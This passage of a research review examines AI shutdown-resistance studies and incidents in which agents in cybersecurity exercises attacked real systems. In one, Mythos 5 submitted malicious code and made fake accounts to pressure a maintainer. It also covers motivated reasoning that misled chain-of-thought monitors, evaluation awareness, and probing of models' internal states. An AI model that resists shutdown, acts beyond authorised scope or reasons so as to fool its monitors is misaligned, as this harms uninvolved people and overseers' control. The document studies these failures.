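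Some readers were not persuaded that the instructions had been ambiguous. One remarked that if you had agreed to let someone take your pen during a quiz, you wouldn't hide the pen. Another thought the model had understood that staying on was useful, but had given this less weight than an explicit order. One of the post's authors replied that a model might avoid shutdown because it would prevent the task at hand, or because training had left it with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The author considered the first explanation sufficient for the results. The critic answered that this was worrying enough, because a model could rediscover the value of staying on in every new task.

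A Palisade researcher agreed with the reanalysis that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade had never claimed a survival motive. The researcher also reported that some models in Palisade's own tests still resisted when told explicitly that shutdown took priority. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than its own.

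The same reply raised a problem for both sides. With enough searching, researchers can probably find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, and often one that produces it, so readers need to know how hard they searched. Palisade said it found the shutdown result on about its second attempt, which makes the result less likely to be an artifact of one carefully chosen prompt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a later Palisade study in which Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The review accepts this as some evidence of resistance, but notes that the task involved no significant harm and that most of the results for other models could count against widespread resistance. Both sides accept that resistance happens and that the wording of the prompt strongly affects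 it, so they mostly disagree about what it means.

### Scenes with fewer cues

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their office tasks around five principles from Kroiz and colleagues (March 2026), which address many of the problems in the earlier tests:

- *Uncertain causes.* Several explanations of the behavior should be plausible at the start. This excludes scenes in which the model has practically been ordered to misbehave, so that obedience explains everything.
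- *Investigative surprise.* A closer look should be able to overturn the first impression. Otherwise, researchers may only rediscover the plot they wrote.
- *Clear user intent.* The model should know what the user wants. This removes the conflict between instructions that complicated the shutdown test.
- *No implicit nudges.* The scene shouldn't hint at the action under study. This removes the kind of cueing that misled Nim's trainers.
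- *Realism.* The setting should resemble the agent's ordinary work, which gives the model less reason to treat it as a story or a test.

The principles can conflict. To avoid nudging the agent, the office tasks put the incentives in logs, schedules and policy documents rather than in the prompt. But an agent can overlook a document, just as models may have overlooked the subtle clues in *Propensity Inference*.

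Hopman and colleagues (March 2026) tested more realistic scenes with opportunities for self-preservation, gaining resources and protecting the agent's goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' summary, scheming was rare under realistic conditions but very sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged the agent to take more initiative. A persona such as the ruthless shopkeeper may well contain such a snippet. A low rate measured with a plain prompt therefore doesn't show that the same model would rarely scheme with a forceful persona, and a high rate measured with the persona is weak evidence that the model would scheme often without it.

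UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges two criticisms of staged tests. The first is that researchers find alarming behavior by deliberately searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. The second is that the behavior often has a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination* is an attempt to address the second criticism. It provides six environments in which agents do something alarming, so that investigators can practice working out why. They begin by generating rival hypotheses, because confusion, for example, can produce the same action as malice.

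### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Until 2026, one could object to most of these results on the grounds that no real person had been at risk. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve retrieving a hidden piece of data from a target machine. The prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. They said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

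A capture-the-flag exercise is a game with a fictional story, and a model playing a hacker will try to break into things, so role-play remains a reasonable hypothesis here. In July, Anthropic offered a related explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it regretted drawing such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

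The later analysis found different problems in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its choices depended on whether it seemed to have permission, though it had hardly tried to check.

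An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It eventually recognized its mistake and stopped attacking. In most of Anthropic's replays it continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and then accessed a real company's database. It kept writing during the run that it was in a simulation. Anthropic replayed the run with stronger signs that the setting was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

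At several points, Mythos 5 responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This is perhaps the clearest evidence of effective pursuit in the incident, because the model was choosing a step for its effect on the task and had found one that didn't depend on whether the environment was real.

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain why Mythos 5 misread the evidence. Anthropic showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Something about the task or its long history had made the model worse at judging the evidence.

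### Telling the model that the target is real

A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at UK AISI, which had deliberately given agents internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

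In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run without access to the real internet. In a long run, a program periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then either continued its task for up to 50 turns or answered questions about the situation.

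With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every sample, including the 25 with all 16 clarifications, so the true rate with 16 clarifications was probably at least 89%. The researchers count preparing an attack as continuing it, so some runs may not have ended with a completed attack.

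When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. This instruction influenced the model far more than the facts that made it necessary. Three attacks after a direct prohibition are still alarming, although the researchers note that such instructions would normally appear in the prompt rather than in a summary.

Those results fit badly with the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it took the maintainer for a fictional character. If that were the reason, the attacks should have become less common as the model's answers changed. The model may have been determined to pursue its goal, or it may have been continuing a plan already in its context. The summary came from just before the model submitted the code, so it already contained a plan of attack, and Arike and colleagues found with trading agents that models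 tend to continue the pattern in their own record. Replaying the run from an earlier point, before the model had settled on this target, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did this. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this pattern was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

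### Reasons that all point one way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking otherwise, of which they identified 15 types. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a real exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be one. That conclusion follows only if the attack was part of the exercise.

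All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let a model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about the training.

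A simpler possibility is that Mythos 5 had seen so many artificial exercises that it expected everything to be artificial. To test this, an evaluator could create a task that succeeds only if the user is real, such as getting a real user's opinion of a product. If the model then gives equally bad reasons for concluding that an obviously scripted user is human, it is reasoning toward whatever conclusion helps the task. If it still concludes that everyone is simulated, it has a fixed expectation.

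The bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. *Gaming the Judge* produced the same kind of error deliberately by rewriting an agent's reasoning, whereas in the Mythos 5 incident the agent wrote the misleading reasoning itself.

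### Stopped by scruples or by obstacles

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a specified target and a record of failed attempts. They counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and examined the reasoning of those that stopped.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
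|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it saw no workable way to carry out an attack, so an easier route or more skill might change its behavior. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, since models often gave several and may not report them accurately. The score for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

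### Two ways of suspecting a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all these figures. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms that can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid in reality, so a test would overestimate how often it misbehaves. A model that thinks someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) may behave better than usual, so a test would underestimate its misbehavior.

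The first form is a particular problem with GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the others. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The attacks still violated its instructions, because the targets were outside the scope of the exercise even within the simulation.

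The second form makes Anthropic's apparent progress harder to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer and better-behaved Claude models raised this possibility much more often. The newer models' low attack rates could reflect better alignment, better detection of tests, or both. Similarly, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized an evaluation.

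Discarding every run in which the model mentions a simulation would be a mistake, because models also mention simulations during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% for such mentions in OpenAI's internal use of its models. Suppose a model handles a million real tasks and 10,000 tests, and says it is in a simulation in 0.76% of the real tasks and half of the tests. It would then make 7,600 false statements and 5,000 true ones. An evaluator who discarded all these runs would lose evidence about how the model behaves when it mistakes real work for a simulation.

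It seems better to report the rates separately for runs with and without statements that the scenario is a test, and then to vary the evidence that it is real, as both investigations did. This approach has limits, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and runs in which it mentions its suspicion may differ from the others in further ways. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Since it was simulated, it is hard to know what they would have done in a real environment that they believed was a simulation.

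### "It was only role-play"

The claim that an agent was only role-playing can mean that it had no malicious desires of its own. The incidents don't refute this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises, and an agent can break into a company while looking for a flag without having any such goals.

The claim can also mean that the agent was imitating a hacker without regard to whether its actions worked. This reading is much harder to defend, because Mythos 5 kept working on the exercise for hours, overcame obstacles that nobody had arranged for it, and chose steps that would succeed on real systems. Summerfield and colleagues' actor can safely threaten a rival on stage because the weapon is a prop. The agents had working tools, and their actions had the same effects on real systems whatever the agents thought those systems were.

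A third meaning is a prediction that the agent would have stopped if it had understood that the setting was real. This can be tested, and the results vary by model and situation. The internal research model stopped when it recognized its mistake, though it usually didn't in replays. Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replay when the evidence became unambiguous, but in AISI's replay it continued through 16 clarifications. For a company deciding whether to give such an agent internet access, the agent's response to evidence that the setting is real matters more than whether it was playing a part.

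## Evidence from inside the model

In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm a real person, then carried on with the attack. The same answers and actions can come from different internal states, so they don't by themselves show what the model took to be true. Some researchers have therefore tried to read those states directly.

### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which hold the results of the model's processing so far. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one piece of information from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. To train one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations at its last token. They then look for weights that give true statements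 a high score and false ones a low score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call the model's "truth direction". They test the probe on statements they did not use to train it, and neither the training nor the testing changes the model.

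A truth probe might have helped explain the false reports in the office tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash described an unapproved transfer as "finance-approved", it may have lost track of what it had done. A low truth score for that claim would have counted against this explanation. But the score would not have shown why the model wrote the claim, since a truth probe measures what a model represents as true, not what it is trying to achieve. Probing also requires access to the model's activations, so most outside researchers can only probe open-weight models.

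### Fifteen characters with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a model that plays a character also comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. Their test is one way to approach Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realizing it. They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Thucydides and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

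For each persona, the experiment used 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The claims Darwin would have believed included one that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A long prompt can shift a probe's scores for all statements, so comparing the two sets matters more than either set's scores alone.

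They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life appeared in the context, without the character's name.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The persona prompt stayed in place.
- Open Character Training, a more intensive method, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

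For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material misbehaves much more broadly. Their main example was a model trained on bad medical advice, and 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned.

The prompt was enough to produce a convincing character. Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models, answered every question about details such as its name, birthplace and era as the character would. Fine-tuning gave almost the same result, 98.4%. The biographical facts produced the character only half the time, and mostly for famous people.

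Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact. To compare models, they rescaled its scores:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On the calibrated scale, a typical false statement is at 0 and a typical true one at 1. Prompting changed little. In one layer of Llama, it lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement, by 0.91 for the character's false beliefs and by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The character's false beliefs were therefore somewhat protected, but their scores still fell. They moved closer to the true statements only because those fell further, by 1.61 for truths the character would also have accepted. On the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the protection was about 0.03 on the calibrated scale.

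The researchers also tested how firmly the trained models stood by false claims. They wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows:

| Training | Shift toward "true" (0 to 1) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
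|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model fine-tuned on in-character examples is the clearest case of role performance. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as Darwin or Curie. It defended true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to pressure.

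Open Character Training went further, making Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, even though it also started from a persona. So models that are all described as "only playing a character" can differ greatly in how committed they are to the character's beliefs.

The shifts in the table are less comparable than they look. The figure for the misaligned model comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, rather than from a character's outdated science. Sturgeon and colleagues also measured it at layer 56, whereas the 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the shift for Open Character Training is 0.20.

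Training can also rotate the truth direction, so the researchers usually trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. With the original probe, the layer-56 figure for Open Character Training falls to 0.04. Keeping the original direction but recalibrating the scale raises it to 0.39. It seems fairly safe to conclude that ordinary persona fine-tuning moved the truth representation little and that the misaligned model's representation moved more. The size of the shift under Open Character Training is much less certain.

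The behavioral tests have a weakness too. The misaligned models defended false claims about many subjects, including harmless facts for which the probe showed almost no shift, so the challenge probably measured, in part, a general tendency to stand by any claim.

### Truth or plausibility

A truth probe might detect how plausible a statement sounds, or how likely it is to appear in text, rather than whether it is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. After fine-tuning on in-character examples, the characters' false beliefs had an average calibrated score of 0.43 on Llama. The shift was only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before anyone induced a persona. The probe evidently scored these outdated scientific claims as much less false than ordinary falsehoods, as we would expect if it partly tracks plausibility.

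The researchers did rule out the possibility that the truth probe was just detecting what the character would say. They trained a second probe to separate claims the character would believe from claims it would reject. This probe was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

They also found that the truth score helped predict behavior. Among the models fine-tuned on in-character examples, the chance of defending a claim rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. This could be because plausible claims are easier to defend, but the relationship persisted, though more weakly, when the researchers used the change in a claim's score during training instead of the score itself. This is modest evidence that the probe captures something about commitment that isn't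 obvious from the character's speech.

Other studies suggest that how well truth probes work depends on the setting. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the assumption that every model has a consistent truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction changes with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. A probe did no better than chance on statements that required counting more than two items in a list. A truth probe might therefore fail on a claim as simple as "there are thirty green crates on the north dock".

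The most serious challenge comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed long conversations and asked the questions again. For each set of questions, they calculated

margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

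A negative margin means that the probe classifies the answers backwards. In one conversation, the model appeared to describe the power of chakras and eventually to call itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about chakras became negative. Gemma hadn't written that conversation, so its representations can change without it producing a role.

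In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. The readings barely changed after a story explicitly framed as science fiction, about a civilization inside the sun. The model seems to have adapted much more to apparently playing a role than to telling a story.

Lampinen and colleagues think a flipped truth representation reflects the role the model is playing at that moment rather than a change of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues treat a truth representation that barely moves as the sign of shallow role-play. Because these nearly opposite results have both been attributed to role-play, an evaluator can't use either one as a test for it.

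The studies may conflict because they used different models and tested different kinds of statements. Sturgeon and colleagues scored bare statements about the world, most of them unrelated to anything said before, while the flips occurred on topics the conversation had already covered, sometimes including the nature of the model itself.

The wording of a persona prompt may also matter. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, nor did instructions to be an obviously fictional character. They suspect that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about its identity. Their evidence is behavioral, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation with a probe.

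### A map and a plan

Even an accurate truth probe would miss most of the information an agent needs to reach a goal, such as its location and what it intends to do next. Arghal and colleagues looked for this information in GPT-OSS-20B, the model they had tested on grids and mazes.

The first probe was a small neural network that took the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the destination, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map of what the model had apparently represented.

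The map was right for about 70% of squares but rather blurred. It usually put the agent and the destination within two squares of their true positions, but it often marked several neighboring squares too, and it showed walls in much less detail. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum, scored 39.1% on grids where the network scored 75.7%. The model may store the map in a complicated form, or the network may have worked out part of it itself.

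A second probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the best version of the probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because routes across a grid often repeat the same move.

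After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but it became worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves. Overall accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal state away from the layout and a longer plan and toward the choice of the next move. An evaluator interested in an agent's longer plans should therefore probe it both before and after it reasons. For the next move, reading the finished reasoning may work better than the probe.

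The researchers then checked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves began a shortest route on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. An agent that heads for the wrong square because it has misplaced the destination is still pursuing its goal, but with wrong information.

The reverse comparison weakens this argument. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real one in the smallest grids, and 61.1% were still right in the largest. The agent was evidently using information that the probe had missed. Some of the agreement between the agent's mistakes and the decoded map could also be coincidence, since there are only four directions and often two of them are correct.

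### Information the model may not use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's choices. Besides reading activations with a probe, researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. They often reuse the probe's direction for this, assuming that the best direction for detecting something is also the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines that assumption.

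A probe that detects truth may rely on activations that don't affect what the model treats as true. Suppose one activation rises when a statement is true but also when it is long, and a second rises only with length. A good truth probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the effect of length. Lowering the second activation would then raise the probe's score, but it would not make the model treat anything as true.

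Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between two extremes:

mean difference = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

discriminant = Σ⁻¹ × mean difference

Here Σ describes how the activations vary among statements of the same kind, and multiplying by its inverse cancels irrelevant variation, such as differences in length. Across three models and many layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations for truthfulness and sentiment. The researchers held side effects on unrelated text constant, so the best steering direction didn't work better just because it disturbed the model more. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of what drives behavior, though models may still use what the probe detects.

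Arghal and colleagues tested this more directly with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They took a run in which the agent or the destination stood elsewhere, so that a different move was correct, and copied its activations into the original run. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but replacing all layers at once always did. The information that guides the move is probably spread over many layers, and what the probe reads in any single layer isn't enough to control the move.

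Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success finding an internal state that guides action. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write programs from prompts that listed two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a list contained a palindrome. Among the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, they found 122 whose combined output encoded the next subtask.

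They inserted this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. Three tokens before the code for a subtask began, the description was right in at least 90% of cases. When they inserted the output into a program in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same subtask in that language. The encoding therefore specified what to do but not how, which is also what we look for in an agent that can change its methods.

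The researchers then changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the task description, and the model switched to a different subtask about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. Their evidence for the comparison is weaker. Transferring the record of progress from another run produced the predicted subtask about 57% of the time, against 3% with randomly chosen heads.

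This is the closest thing so far to an internal test of whether a model has a goal, but the experiments that changed the model's actions covered only short coding tasks without a persona. Outside coding, the researchers only read out what the heads encoded. In word tasks with an unstated rule, such as giving the antonym, the readout identified the rule 36.2% of the time on average. In a few chats with a misaligned model, it contained hints of the drastic advice the model was about to give. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size did not reliably keep to a subgoal when an unexpected obstacle appeared. An agent that only performs would presumably have subgoals as well, and its next one might be to give a speech about green crates.

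### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared a model's internal states when it acts out a goal with those when it effectively pursues the same goal. The role-play study uses personas but tests only beliefs, and someone can share all of Darwin's beliefs without wanting to finish his book. There is no character to perform in the grid study, although it does involve a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes a research program that includes interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store goals from the mere appearance of goals.

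The main difficulty is getting labeled examples to train a probe. Smith and colleagues point out that a model playing a deceptive character may have no intention to deceive anyone, so a detector trained on such scenes may learn to recognize something other than intent to deceive. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained to recognize test-like prompts put most of the deception datasets on the "test" side, clearly apart from a set of ordinary instructions. This gives some reason to worry that a detector trained on staged deception could learn to recognize the staging instead.

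Researchers could get better labels from behavior. They could give many agents the same persona, then block the main lane on the dock partway through the run. They could then test whether a probe can predict, from activations recorded before the lane was blocked, which agents would find another route.

The researchers would first have to check that every agent could find a way around the obstacle when asked to, or the probe might only detect that ability. They would also need to test the probe on a different obstacle, such as a broken forklift. If the probe predicted adaptation better than a judge who had read the same part of the transcript, it would add to the behavioral evidence. Patching activations from an agent that adapted into one that didn't could then show whether those activations help cause the adaptation.
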